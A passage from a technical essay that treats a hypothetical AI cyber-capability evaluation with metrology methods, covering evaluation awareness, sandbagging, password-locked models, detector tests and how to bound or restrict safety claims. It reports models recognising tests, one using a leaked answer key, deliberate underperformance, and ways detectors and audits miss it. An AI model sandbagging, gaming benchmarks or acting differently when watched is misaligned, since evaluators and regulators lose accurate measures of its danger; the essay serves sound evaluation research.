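The first model has an ED of 1 − 0 = 1, and the second has an ED of ½ − ½ = 0. Both have a mean score of ½, so ED can't be calculated from the mean alone. More runs would make the estimate of that mean more precise but wouldn't help tell the models apart.

The mean can still limit ED. With equal shares of the two contexts, P_T + P_D is twice the mean, so a mean of 42% allows any ED between −84 and +84 points. That range is nearly useless, but a mean of 2% allows only −4 to +4. If a model fails almost every task in a genuine mixture of tests and real use, its success rates in the two contexts can't differ much.

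Most evaluations include no real use, which makes their position worse than the one in the proof. Their mean is P_T, which places no limit on P_D. In the invented evaluation, all 500 runs took place on practice networks, and the corrected success rate is 42%. The result would be the same whether the model succeeds on real networks 42% or 60% of the time. An ED of −8 points or lower would put the model at or above the 50% threshold.

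The proof applies only to procedures that discard the context of each run. An evaluator who recorded the contexts in the two-model example would see scores of 1 and 0 for one model and ½ and ½ for the other. Recording contexts allows an ordinary controlled comparison, like those used for computing budget and contamination. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose one in which the evaluator builds a realistic counterpart of each test context and asks people who don't know which is which to tell them apart. The same version of the model then attempts the tasks in both contexts, and the difference in scores estimates ED. Removing suspicious cues one at a time shows which ones cause the difference.

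Precision would be a lesser obstacle. The invented evaluator has not run the experiment, but if it built a realistic version of all 100 tasks and the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 30 points, as they did for contamination, the standard uncertainty of ED would be 30/√100, or 3.0 points. That is small enough to distinguish an ED of −8 points from zero.

The experiment would measure the difference in the model's behaviour between two sets of contexts, both built by the evaluator. If the model recognised both as tests, it could behave the same way in each but differently on a real network, and the estimate would be zero. The two-model proof applies here too, with contexts that only look real in place of the tests. If human raters can't tell the versions apart, that offers some reassurance, but Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that a model may detect features that people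 do not.

The choice of contexts can also change the sign of the ED. Nayan and colleagues found that 35 models complied, on average, with 18.0% of HarmBench requests when the prompt had no added framing, 13.2% when it mentioned that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If the graded version is the test, the ED is +1 point with the "real" version as deployment and −4.8 points with the plain request as deployment. Both choices are defensible, which is why Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent parties, as well as the developer, to have a say in what counts as deployment.

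Records of real use are a better starting point for realistic evaluation tasks than invented scenarios. AISI summarised anonymised tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code, a programming tool, and ran them through the scaffold it uses for evaluations. Because the tasks were real, this helped separate cases where the task led the model to recognise an evaluation from cases where something else did. Network attack evaluations have no equivalent, because the real use is a crime against someone's network. When nobody can construct a defensible deployment context, Vishwarupe and colleagues treat ED as undetermined and restrict the safety claim accordingly.

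### Evidence that models recognise tests

The best-known incident involves Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions. Anthropic reported it in March 2026. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues' summary, the model noted that a question was extremely specific and combined many constraints, and suggested that it was being evaluated on BrowseComp. It then found the answer key and used it, relying on the same skill at finding things on the web that the benchmark was supposed to measure.

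Correcting for unintended solutions changed the score only slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that an improved detector found three more unintended solutions in the transcripts from the best single-agent configuration. Anthropic marked them as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The detector found 11 in a multi-agent configuration. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight of them, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

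A correction of 0.24 points is smaller than the random variation in most evaluations. The part due to the model recognising the benchmark could be even smaller, because the system card does not separate those cases from other unintended solutions. But the original detector missed all of these cases, and the improved one may have missed others. The incident is stronger evidence that a model can identify a test and act on it than that the resulting bias is large.

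A model can also represent internally that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description, scoring each description by how closely the reconstruction matches the original. The descriptions showed signs of test recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. The figure was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, although the model never said it suspected a test. It was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

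These percentages depend on descriptions that are hard to check. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes invent details that are not in the text. Still, they seem to carry real information. In an experiment with a model that Anthropic had given a hidden motive, an auditor with access to the descriptions identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The comparison with real conversations is also weakened because users' chats differ from benchmark problems in content as well as in context. Ordinary programming work would be a fairer control. The 26% figure is a rate of apparent recognition, and it gives no value for ED because nobody measured how the model performed on matched tasks in real use.

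AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in the system card, compared what models mentioned with what they could identify when asked.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated without a prompt | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identifies a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks out the evaluation from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |

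Mentions of testing in transcripts fell by four fifths between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while the scores in the other two rows rose. An evaluator who only searched transcripts would therefore have concluded that awareness fell. The rise from 12.5% to 45.5% probably overstates the change, because a model that had become more willing to answer "evaluation" would also score higher on that question. Having the model choose between two conversations removes most of that problem, and its score on that task rose by 8 points, where chance is 50%.

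None of these rows shows what the model recognised while it was working. Donnelly and colleagues note that asking a model about an interaction afterwards does not reveal whether it identified the test at the time, and that a falling rate of mentions could mean either that the model recognises tests less often or that it says so less often when it does. The rate also depends on the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw high levels of stated awareness in early versions of the same model, decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

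Later models can still tell tests from real use. AISI tested models including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and found that all of them could reliably distinguish its test scenarios from deployment data when asked.

Nayan and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators should not expect these measures to agree. The team tested stated recognition by asking 37 models to classify transcripts, and scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Of these models, 24 scored significantly above chance (0.5), and the best reached 0.714, below a human figure of 0.819 from earlier work. Much of this performance came from sensitivity to format. When test-like formatting appeared equally in tests and in ordinary requests, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had done well fell to about chance.

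Probes of the models' internal signals could still separate the two kinds of context almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98, after rewriting had pushed the models' own answers below chance. Only one of the study's 15 correlations between measures of awareness was significant, the one between a model's ability to detect tests and its resistance to changes in framing. With at most 37 models, the study could easily miss correlations of 0.3 or less, so some of the other 14 may be real but weak. Still, a low reading on one measure is poor evidence of a low reading on another. The models were fairly small, with up to 32 billion parameters, and the pattern may differ in the largest systems.

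### Whether recognition changes the score

Recognising a test affects the measurement only if it changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence on this is mixed. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stated awareness had little causal effect on the benchmark behaviour of open reasoning models, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such statements made another open model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a stronger result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour and inserting such reasoning reduced it.

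Most of this work measures propensity, and there is much less evidence about capability. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers found directions in Claude Opus 4.6's activations that distinguish prompts about testing from prompts about ordinary conversation, and weakened them while the model worked. One of these interventions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated audits, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. Random directions, used as a control, had much smaller effects. Weakening the testing-related directions did not significantly change scores on two sets of questions about practical biology.

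That is mild evidence against sandbagging on those questions. However, the intervention did not completely remove recognition of tests, as internal signs of it remained fairly common in another test. The biology questions are also separate from the evaluations that Anthropic's safety policy requires, where a model would have more to gain by failing. Anthropic suggests that the model may spot attempts at misuse partly by checking whether a situation is a test. If so, it would do the same in real use, and the increase in misbehaviour would not mean that the audits were misleading.

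These results give no usable number for the invented evaluation, because the published shifts concern other models and mostly other properties, and they differ in sign. An evaluator could not use them to justify correcting for ED or claiming that it is zero.

### Disturbance in physical measurement

A metrologist might reply that none of this is new, because physical measurements also disturb their objects. Official definitions allow for it. JCGM's *measurand*, an entry in its vocabulary of metrology, states that measuring may change the object so that the quantity measured differs from the one defined, and that a correction is then necessary. The example is again a voltmeter that draws current, which here lowers the voltage of a battery. If the battery has internal resistance r, the meter has resistance R and the reading is V, the undisturbed voltage is

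V₀ = V(1 + r/R).

With r at 1 ohm and R at 1,000 ohms, the reading is too low by about 0.1%, and the technician can correct it.

The reply is right about much of the evidence. Sensitivity to wording, format and sampling temperature is a non-strategic disturbance, and an evaluator can study it with controlled comparisons, as a laboratory studies the effects of heat. A model can also still be measured even though its score depends on context.

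A technician can correct a battery's voltage reading for the meter's effect because a law relates that effect to two resistances that can be measured separately. The technician can also check the correction by using a meter with ten times the resistance, which should shrink the error tenfold. No comparable law relates a model's score to the realism of a test. An evaluator can try to make a test more realistic, but has no guarantee that each improvement will bring the score closer to its value in real use.

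Models can also learn how they are tested. In one study cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents describing how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning that they were being tested. A published account of a test may end up in the training data of the next model that takes it, whereas publishing a voltmeter's resistance does not change any battery. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore expect auditors to keep some of their methods private and to replace them regularly.

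The largest difference would arise with a model that underperformed on purpose. The battery's voltage drop depends on the current, not on why it is being measured. A sandbagging model could aim for a score below the threshold, so the size of the bias would depend on where the regulator had set the threshold. Lowering the hypothetical threshold from 50% to 40% could then change the score as well as the verdict.

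## When a source of bias has no observable indicator: rejecting, bounding or restricting the result

An observable indicator is something the evaluator can record that changes with the presence or size of a bias. The inventory for the invented evaluation lists no reliable indicator for sandbagging, because a model that sandbags and a model that cannot do the task both produce a failed run. The remedy depends on why the indicator is missing.

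Sometimes an indicator exists but nobody recorded it. METR, a third-party evaluator, was partly in this position when it evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Sandbagging might show in a model's written reasoning. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and hoped to cover the reasoning in all its main runs in future evaluations. Evaluators can fix this problem by repeating the runs and recording the reasoning. Until then, the bias is unmeasured and may still be present.

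More often the evaluator has an indirect indicator, which changes with the bias but also with other things. A jump in score after fine-tuning could mean the model had been holding back, or that the training taught it something new. To know how far to trust the indicator, the evaluator has to test it on models whose behaviour is known.

There may also be no known indicator. For example, a model might fail hacking tasks by reflex, without writing anything about it. Instrument makers sometimes solve this problem by building an indicator in. Adel and colleagues describe a thermocouple, a type of temperature sensor, whose readings drift by an unknown amount at high temperatures. The National Physical Laboratory put a small piece of metal with a known melting point inside it. The reading levels off when the metal melts, and the difference between that reading and the melting point gives the drift.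 An evaluator could similarly add tasks that the model can certainly do, but this would not catch a model that sandbagged only on the other tasks.

### Whether to reject the measurement

One argument for rejecting a result with such a bias is that evaluators cannot state its total uncertainty, and Adel and colleagues stress that a measurement reported without its uncertainty is incomplete. Sandbagging is a recognised effect that could be large, and evaluators have no way to make the correction that JCGM requires. If they add up the other rows of the budget anyway, the total will look like a limit on the error while omitting a bias that would make the model look safer than it is. Rejection would also give developers a reason to provide the access that might make an indicator possible.

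The case against rejecting the result is that every measurement has effects nobody has recognised. JCGM accepts that an uncertainty budget has to leave these out, and laboratories still use their results. A rule that discarded any measurement with a conceivable bias of unknown size would discard them all. It would also penalise evaluators for disclosing a bias, since one who listed sandbagging would lose the result, while one who had never thought of it would keep theirs. Rejection also discards sound information about the model's minimum capability. Sandbagging can only make the score too low, because a model can't choose to succeed at something it can't do, so it can't invalidate a claim that the model is at least this capable.

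However, JCGM's concession concerns effects that nobody has thought of, so it does not quite cover sandbagging, which evaluators have thought of. The disagreement is then about how plausible a bias of unknown size must be before evaluators should account for it. An uncertainty budget for a steel gauge has no row for the steel shrinking when observed, because that is implausible. There is more reason to worry about AI models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which models recognised tests, adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems, and schemed in scenarios that researchers had built for the purpose. But METR (2025) searched its archive of test runs for unprompted sandbagging and found none.

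This evidence seems strong enough that the budget should include a row for sandbagging, but far too weak to assume that any given model sandbagged. The evaluator should therefore reject claims that depend on the absence of sandbagging and keep the rest. In the invented evaluation, the developer's claim that the model is below the 50% threshold depends on the absence of sandbagging, unless other evidence can limit how large the bias could be.

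### Bounds from the limits of the scale

An upper limit is always available, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The economist Charles Manski developed a method called partial identification for problems such as surveys with missing answers. The analyst fills in the missing answers with the lowest possible values, then with the highest, and reports the resulting range. The analyst then adds assumptions one at a time to show how much each one narrows the range.

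The corrected success rate in the invented evaluation is 42%, so 58% of runs count as failures. In the worst case, the model could have succeeded in all of them. Leaving aside the other uncertainties, its true success rate is between 42% and 100%. This range holds whatever the model was trying to do, but it includes the threshold, so it can't support the developer's claim.

A worst-case range gives only the limits, with no probabilities for the values between them. If the evaluator instead treated the range as an ordinary Type B bound, with every value equally likely, the correction would be +29 points with a standard uncertainty of 29/√3, or 17 points, and the corrected success rate would be 71%. The evaluator would then conclude that the model probably exceeds the threshold, despite having no information about sandbagging.

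The range can also show how much sandbagging would make the claim false. The corrected rate is 8 points below the threshold, so the model would have to have deliberately failed about 40 of the 500 runs, or 14% of its failures (8/58). The evaluator still does not know whether the model did so, but does know how much sandbagging a search would need to be able to detect.

Further assumptions help only partly. If the model did its best on the 50 tasks with a single weakness, where its recorded success rate was 70%, and a chain of exploits is no easier than a single one, then its true rate on chains is at most 70%. The average over all tasks is then also at most 70%, compared with the recorded 38%. The range is about half as wide as before, but it still includes 50%. There is also no evidence that the model did its best on the easier tasks.

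Worst-case bounds are much more useful when a model scores high, because possible sandbagging can undermine a finding that a model is safe but not a finding that it is dangerous. If the corrected rate had been 60%, the range would have been 60% to 100%, and the model would have been over the threshold however much it had sandbagged.

### Testing a detector on planted biases

An evaluator who wants a narrower range needs evidence about whether the model held back. A detector can provide this only if its accuracy is known, and no natural cases of sandbagging are available to test it on. Researchers therefore train some models to underperform, leave others alone, and check whether the detector can tell them apart.

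Researchers usually make a model hide its abilities with a password lock, as in *The Elicitation Game*. The method comes from *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), in which models imitated a much weaker model whenever the password was missing. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers) still often worked. Greenblatt and colleagues warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task, which could happen with the most dangerous capabilities.

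These experiments tested whether an evaluator could remove a planted bias, which is easier than finding out whether a model has one. METR built the MALT dataset partly to test detectors. It contains 10,919 transcripts of models working on software and research tasks, including about 1,500 runs in which METR had instructed a model to behave in ways that resemble sandbagging. The detectors were language models that read each transcript, and the best caught 80% to 90% of the runs with bad behaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless ones. Access to the tested model's written reasoning was important for detecting sandbagging, probably because much sandbagging does not show in the final output.

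A detector this good would be useful in the invented evaluation. The model failed 285 runs even with the larger token budget. If all of these were honest failures, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 14 flags. If 40 were deliberate, an 80% detection rate would bring the total to about 44 flags, a clear difference. However, a detector's error rates may not hold for a new model. METR used a similar detector, which had caught 79% of artificial examples in MALT, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It flagged 7 of about 51 runs (about 14%), and human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms, although METR may have set the detector to be more sensitive than in the earlier test.

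AISI and its partners ran a harder test, in which one team trained the models and another tried to identify the sandbaggers. Each game had five models, two of them sandbaggers. The testers did not know how many were sandbaggers, but they could compare each model with a weaker one that they knew to be honest. After a trial game with simple models, the teams played a final game in two phases. In the first, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

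| Stage | Sandbaggers caught | Honest models wrongly flagged | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
| Final game, without fine-tuning | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Final game, with fine-tuning | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

After the first phase, the testers wrote that a sandbagging model was "the only model that should be deployed". They also raised false alarms, partly because the other team had given some of the honest models odd habits. One honest model was a copy of the trusted comparison model, altered only to look larger. The testers gave it a 95% probability of sandbagging because they expected a model of the size it appeared to be to do better. Evaluators could make the same mistake if they judge a new model by how well they expect it to perform given its size or training.

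Taylor and colleagues state that ten models and one team of testers are too few to estimate detection rates. Catching one of two sandbaggers is compatible with a true detection rate from about 3% to 97%. The exercise also counted a model as a sandbagger only if it withheld at least 10 percentage points on some evaluation. The invented claim would fail if the model withheld 8 points, and a smaller effect is presumably harder to detect.

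The results on removing the bias were more encouraging. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the evaluation itself fully restored the performance of both sandbaggers, although the researchers established this for one of them only after the game. The same training also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging. It couldn't measure the size of the bias either, because one sandbagger gained about 35 points on hacking tasks when the password showed that it had been withholding only 13.

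For a claim that a model is below a threshold, this overshoot errs on the side of caution. If the hypothetical evaluator fine-tuned a copy of the model and it still scored well below 50%, sandbagging would be a much less likely explanation for the low score. However, the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside evaluators do not always have the access needed to train a model, and that perfect performance is hard to demonstrate on messy, open-ended tasks.

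### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

All these detection rates come from models that researchers trained or instructed to underperform. They apply to models that sandbag without such training or instructions only if the two kinds of model are commutable, meaning that the detection methods respond to both in the same way.

Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers on the AISI exercise, give reasons why planted cases could be harder or easier to catch than natural ones. A model trained to fail does not have to work out when and how to fail. A natural sandbagger would probably need to reason about this, and its written reasoning might give it away. Their sandbaggers may also have had little sense that they were sandbagging, so asking them about it or looking for internal signs of it was less likely to work. But one sandbagger in the trial game had learned from instructions to underperform,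 and it made obviously intentional errors that the testers caught easily.

A natural sandbagger might resist attempts to bring out its abilities, whereas a password lock is easy to remove. This difference matters most for the exercise's best result, in which a single demonstration restored full performance. Both sandbaggers in the final game also came from the same original model, and all the evaluations had answers that a program could check. METR says its planted runs are often obvious, and that some kinds of sandbagging probably leave no trace in a transcript. All of its prompted sandbagging runs came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and METR then used another model to remove mentions of the instructions from the reasoning.

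Evaluators can't directly check whether planted cases of sandbagging resemble natural ones without some natural cases to compare. Any they find will be ones that existing detectors or human reviewers could catch, so a detector could do well on them and still miss the rest. A test on planted cases is still worth running because a detector that fails it deserves little trust, but passing shows only that the detector can catch the planted kind of sandbagging.

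### A judged probability

An evaluator can combine a detector's error rates with a judgement about how likely the model was to sandbag in the first place. Let π be the probability before the test, s the share of sandbaggers that the detector catches and f the share of honest models that it wrongly flags. If the detector does not flag the model, Bayes' theorem gives the remaining probability of sandbagging as

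π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

In the invented evaluation, experts put the initial probability at 10%. The evaluator takes ten copies of an earlier model and trains them to hold back on intrusion tasks, and leaves ten other copies alone. A separate team then tests all 20 without knowing which are which. It catches 6 of the 10 planted cases and raises no false alarms. When the same team tests the new model, it finds nothing. With s = 0.6 and f = 0, the probability that the model is sandbagging falls to

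0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 0.04/0.94 = 4.3%.

Ten planted cases, however, are too few to estimate the detector's sensitivity precisely. A detector that caught only 30% of sandbaggers would still catch six or more out of ten about 5% of the time, so 30% is the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity. At that sensitivity, a clean test lowers the probability of sandbagging only from 10% to 7.2% (0.07/0.97).

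The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. A detector that wrongly flagged 26% of honest models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the ten. With f at 26% and s at 30%, a clean verdict would lower the probability of sandbagging only from 10% to 9.5%. A clean verdict is reassuring only if the detector flags sandbaggers more often than honest models. In the final AISI game, honest models were flagged more often than sandbaggers. Taken literally, the second-phase rates, half of sandbaggers caught and two thirds of honest models flagged, would mean that a clean verdict raises the probability from 10% to 14%. Those rates are far too uncertain to use, but they show that false alarms can make a clean verdict worthless as reassurance.

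The invented test reduces the probability from 10% to 4.3% if natural sandbagging resembles the planted kind. If it doesn't, s could be close to zero for the new model, which would leave the probability at about 10%, assuming no false alarms.

The result also depends on the initial 10%, and there is no record of past cases to base that figure on. After the same clean test, a starting probability of 50% would fall to 29%, and one of 1% would fall to 0.4%. Experts' estimates may not be reliable either. After the first phase, the AISI testers gave each of the three honest models a probability of more than 90% of being a sandbagger, though they may have exaggerated because a sandbagger counted as caught only if they gave it at least 90%.

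Stating a probability of sandbagging has advantages over the usual verbal judgment. METR judged it unlikely that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could or would significantly mislead its evaluators without leaving evidence, but admitted that its evidence was weak. Readers can't tell from this whether METR meant 1% or 20%, or what a regulator should do about it. But a probability of sandbagging doesn't show how many points the model withheld, so the evaluator can't add it to the total as another standard uncertainty.

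### What a developer can vouch for

The developer knows things about a model that no outside test can show, such as what its training rewarded. During its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its measurements and its monitoring of the model's reasoning were not misleading. METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In June 2026, METR (2026) received updated answers to a questionnaire as part of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model.

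The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max summarises OpenAI's answers next to the assumptions they support. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR says it did not independently verify these statements and assumed they were true.

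Developers are better placed to know whether some of these statements are true than others. OpenAI can know what it deliberately trained the model to do, so its statement is fairly good evidence that it did not hide a capability on purpose, provided it is honest. It may not know whether the model learned to sandbag by accident. Taylor and colleagues suggest that this could happen if training against refusals removed only the explicit ones and left hidden underperformance behind. A developer that had made this mistake could truthfully say that it knew of no problem.

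The developer also has an interest in the outcome. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

In addition to relying on assertions, METR argued that the model's results were in line with earlier models, with its performance on other benchmarks and with what OpenAI expected from the amount of training. A model that hid much of its capability would probably have fallen below the trend. Comparison with the trend is therefore a reasonable indirect indicator of a large bias, but a much weaker indicator of a small one, or of sandbagging that had already lowered the earlier models' scores.

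In the invented budget, a developer's assurance about elicitation techniques would be more useful than one about sandbagging. The evaluator allowed 0 to +6 points for untried elicitation, and a developer that had shared its best scaffold could give a reason to narrow that range. For sandbagging, it is safest to state the assertion as a condition of the result and name whoever made it. Readers can then decide whether to accept the condition, and the developer can be held responsible if it proves false.

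### Restricting the claim

The remaining option is to leave the bias unmeasured and claim less. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a procedure for this called TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation). The auditor first records the original claim word for word, along with the property, threshold, model version and intended setting. The auditor then estimates the Evaluation Differential, which is the score in tests minus the score in real use, and assigns the claim to one of four classes.

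| Class | Typical claim | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The model can do a task, or a bound that the differential does not threaten | The claim, for the conditions tested |
| Degraded | How often the model does something in real use | A weaker claim, with a direction or range if known |
| Inverted | The rate in real use is below a threshold, but the differential puts it above | A claim about the test only |
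| Undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the differential | A weakened claim, with a statement of what evidence would settle it |

The developer's threshold claim in the invented evaluation would be inverted if the differential were below −8 points. The evaluator has no estimate of the differential, so the claim is undetermined. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider deception and sandbagging the properties most exposed to inversion, because a model has the strongest incentive to suppress them when it recognises a test.

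Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this outcome. The auditor may lack access, computing budget or tools, which more money or cooperation could fix. Alternatively, the task may exist only as a test, which is nearly the case for network intrusion. More money wouldn't fix that, so the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as the score of a fine-tuned copy.

A practical advantage of TRACE over outright rejection is that its output shows the original and restricted claims side by side, with the reason for the restriction. A regulator can see what the evaluation did establish, and other evaluators can see what to try next. The distinction between kinds of claim also matches how sandbagging works, because the possibility that a model deliberately underperformed does not cast doubt on its successes.

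Counting undetermined claims as "weakened" pending further audit seems too lenient, though, when the claim is that a model is below a threshold. An estimate of how often something happens can become vaguer and still be useful, but a threshold claim informs a yes-or-no decision about whether to add safeguards. A developer could release the model on the strength of a weakened claim, just as if the claim had not been weakened. For thresholds, it would be safer to treat an undetermined claim like an inverted one and withdraw it from real use.

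### Which claims fall and which survive

The cases above suggest a rule for any bias of unknown size. A claim is unsupported if the bias could make it false and no evidence shows that the bias is smaller than the margin by which the result supports the claim. The claim stands if correcting the bias could only strengthen it, or if it describes only what happened in the test. An otherwise unsupported claim can still be made conditionally, by stating the assumption on which it depends.

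Applied to sandbagging in the invented evaluation, the rule gives these results.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Under the test conditions, 190 of 500 runs succeeded | Survives | It says nothing about withheld ability |
| The model can succeed in about 42% of attempts or more | Survives | Sandbagging could only make this an underestimate |
| The model is below 50% if it withheld less than 8 points | Survives | It states its assumption |
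| The chance that the model is sandbagging is 4.3% | Survives only as a conditional claim | It assumes the 10% prior and that natural cases resemble planted ones |
| The model's success rate is 42%, give or take the combined uncertainty | Falls | The uncertainty has no upper limit short of 100% |
| The model is below 50% | Falls | Deliberate failure in 14% of the failed runs would make it false |

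The surviving claims are still subject to the other uncertainties in the budget, which could use up part of the 8-point margin. The rule does not require the evaluator to suspect the model of sandbagging. The clean test and the developer's assurances may justify thinking that sandbagging is unlikely, and a regulator may decide to accept a 4.3% or 7.2% risk. The evaluation report should present that as a decision to tolerate the risk.

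## Adding up the budget and comparing the total with a danger threshold

The invented evaluation has a corrected success rate of 42%, a random uncertainty of 4.4 points, three corrections, each with its own uncertainty, and two ranges that no experiment has narrowed. To test the developer's claim that the model is below the 50% threshold, the evaluator must use these figures to calculate an upper bound on the true rate. The methods below give bounds from 42% to 66%.

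### Rules for combining errors

Piano gives the general rule. Suppose a result depends on inputs X₁ to X_N, which have standard uncertainties u₁ to u_N. The variance of the result is then approximately

u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼ cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The sensitivity coefficient cᵢ is the amount by which the result changes when input i changes by one unit. The covariance of two inputs is positive if their errors tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if they are independent.

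If the errors are independent, the second sum is zero, which leaves the root-sum-of-squares rule. The grader and contamination corrections in the invented evaluation have standard uncertainties of 1.4 and 1.3 points, so together they contribute √(1.4² + 1.3²), or about 1.9 points. This is less than their sum of 2.7 because independent errors often have opposite signs and partly cancel. Independence is a reasonable assumption here because the two figures come from separate experiments.

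Most of the sensitivity coefficients in the invented evaluation are 1, because the corrections add points. The exception is the grader formula, which magnifies errors in the pass rate by about 9%. The figures below leave this coefficient out; including it throughout the calculation would raise the final bound by about 1 point.

Errors with a shared cause need the covariance term. If ρ is the correlation between two errors and both coefficients are 1, the rule becomes

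u² = u₁² + u₂² + 2ρu₁u₂.

At ρ = 1 this gives u = u₁ + u₂, and at ρ = −1 it gives u = |u₁ − u₂|. In the invented evaluation, the original score and the token correction come from the same 100 tasks. A task can gain from a larger token budget only if the model failed some runs on it at the original budget. A sample with unusually many such tasks would probably have a lower original score and a larger correction, so the two errors would partly cancel. The evaluator can avoid estimating this covariance by calculating each task's success rate at 50 million tokens and using the spread of those rates directly.

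Straight addition is right when errors are perfectly correlated, or when the evaluator has a firm limit on each error and wants a total that holds however the errors are related. It assumes every error takes its worst value at the same time, so it becomes very pessimistic as the list grows. Ten independent errors of 1 point each add up to 10 points, but their root-sum-of-squares is 3.2 points.

These rules all give a standard uncertainty, u. To turn u into a bound, the evaluator also needs the shape of the distribution. The usual assumption is a normal distribution, for which 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645u. One-sided or skewed errors can make that assumption wrong. The evaluator can instead use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each error from its own distribution, calculates the result and repeats this many thousands of times. The bound is the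 value that 95% of the results fall below.

### Total analytical error

Medical laboratories often use a different method. Their total analytical error is

TE = |bias| + 1.65s,

where s is the standard deviation of repeated measurements. Some laboratories use a different multiplier. Suppose a blood glucose test reads 2% too high on average and its repeated results have a standard deviation of 3%. The total analytical error is 2 + 1.65 × 3, or 7%. The laboratory compares this with an allowable total error, the largest error that clinicians can tolerate for that test. If the limit is 10%, the test is good enough.

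The bias is added in full because it shifts every patient's result in the same direction and so doesn't cancel out. A metrologist following JCGM's guide would instead correct for the 2% bias and include only the uncertainty of the correction. That is better when the laboratory knows the bias well, but an AI evaluation may have biases whose direction is clear but whose size is not, which can't be corrected properly. Using total analytical error, the evaluator can add the largest plausible bias in full and combine everything else by root-sum-of-squares. The result is only as reliable as the limit on the bias, which may be a guess.

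### The completed budget

Root-sum-of-squares requires a standard uncertainty for every row, including the two unresolved ranges in the invented evaluation. If the evaluator treats every value in a range as equally likely, the range of 0 to +4 points for further tokens is centred on +2, with a standard uncertainty of 2/√3, or 1.2. The range of 0 to +6 points for untried elicitation is centred on +3, with a standard uncertainty of 3/√3, or 1.7.

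| Source | Shift in the estimate (points) | Standard uncertainty (points) | Share of variance (rounded) | Direction of the remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, runs and scaffolds | 0 | 4.4 | 65% | Either way |
| Tokens, 10 to 50 million | +5 | 1.5 | 8% | Either way |
| Grader | +1 | 1.4 | 7% | Either way |
| Contamination | −2 | 1.3 | 6% | Either way |
| Tokens, 50 to 100 million | +2 | 1.2 | 5% | Up to 2 points either way, if the range is right |
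| Untried elicitation | +3 | 1.7 | 10% | Up to 3 points either way, if the range is right |
| Combined | +9 | 5.4 | 100% | |
| Sandbagging | Unknown | Unknown | | Score too low |

The estimate is now 38 + 9 = 47%, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 47 + 1.645 × 5.4, or about 56%. Five of the nine added points are midpoints of the unresolved ranges, not measurements, so the evaluator should also publish the 42% estimate, which excludes them.

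Other methods give different bounds from the same evidence.

| Method | Calculation | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: raw score, independent runs, no bias | 38 + 1.645 × 2.2 | 42% |
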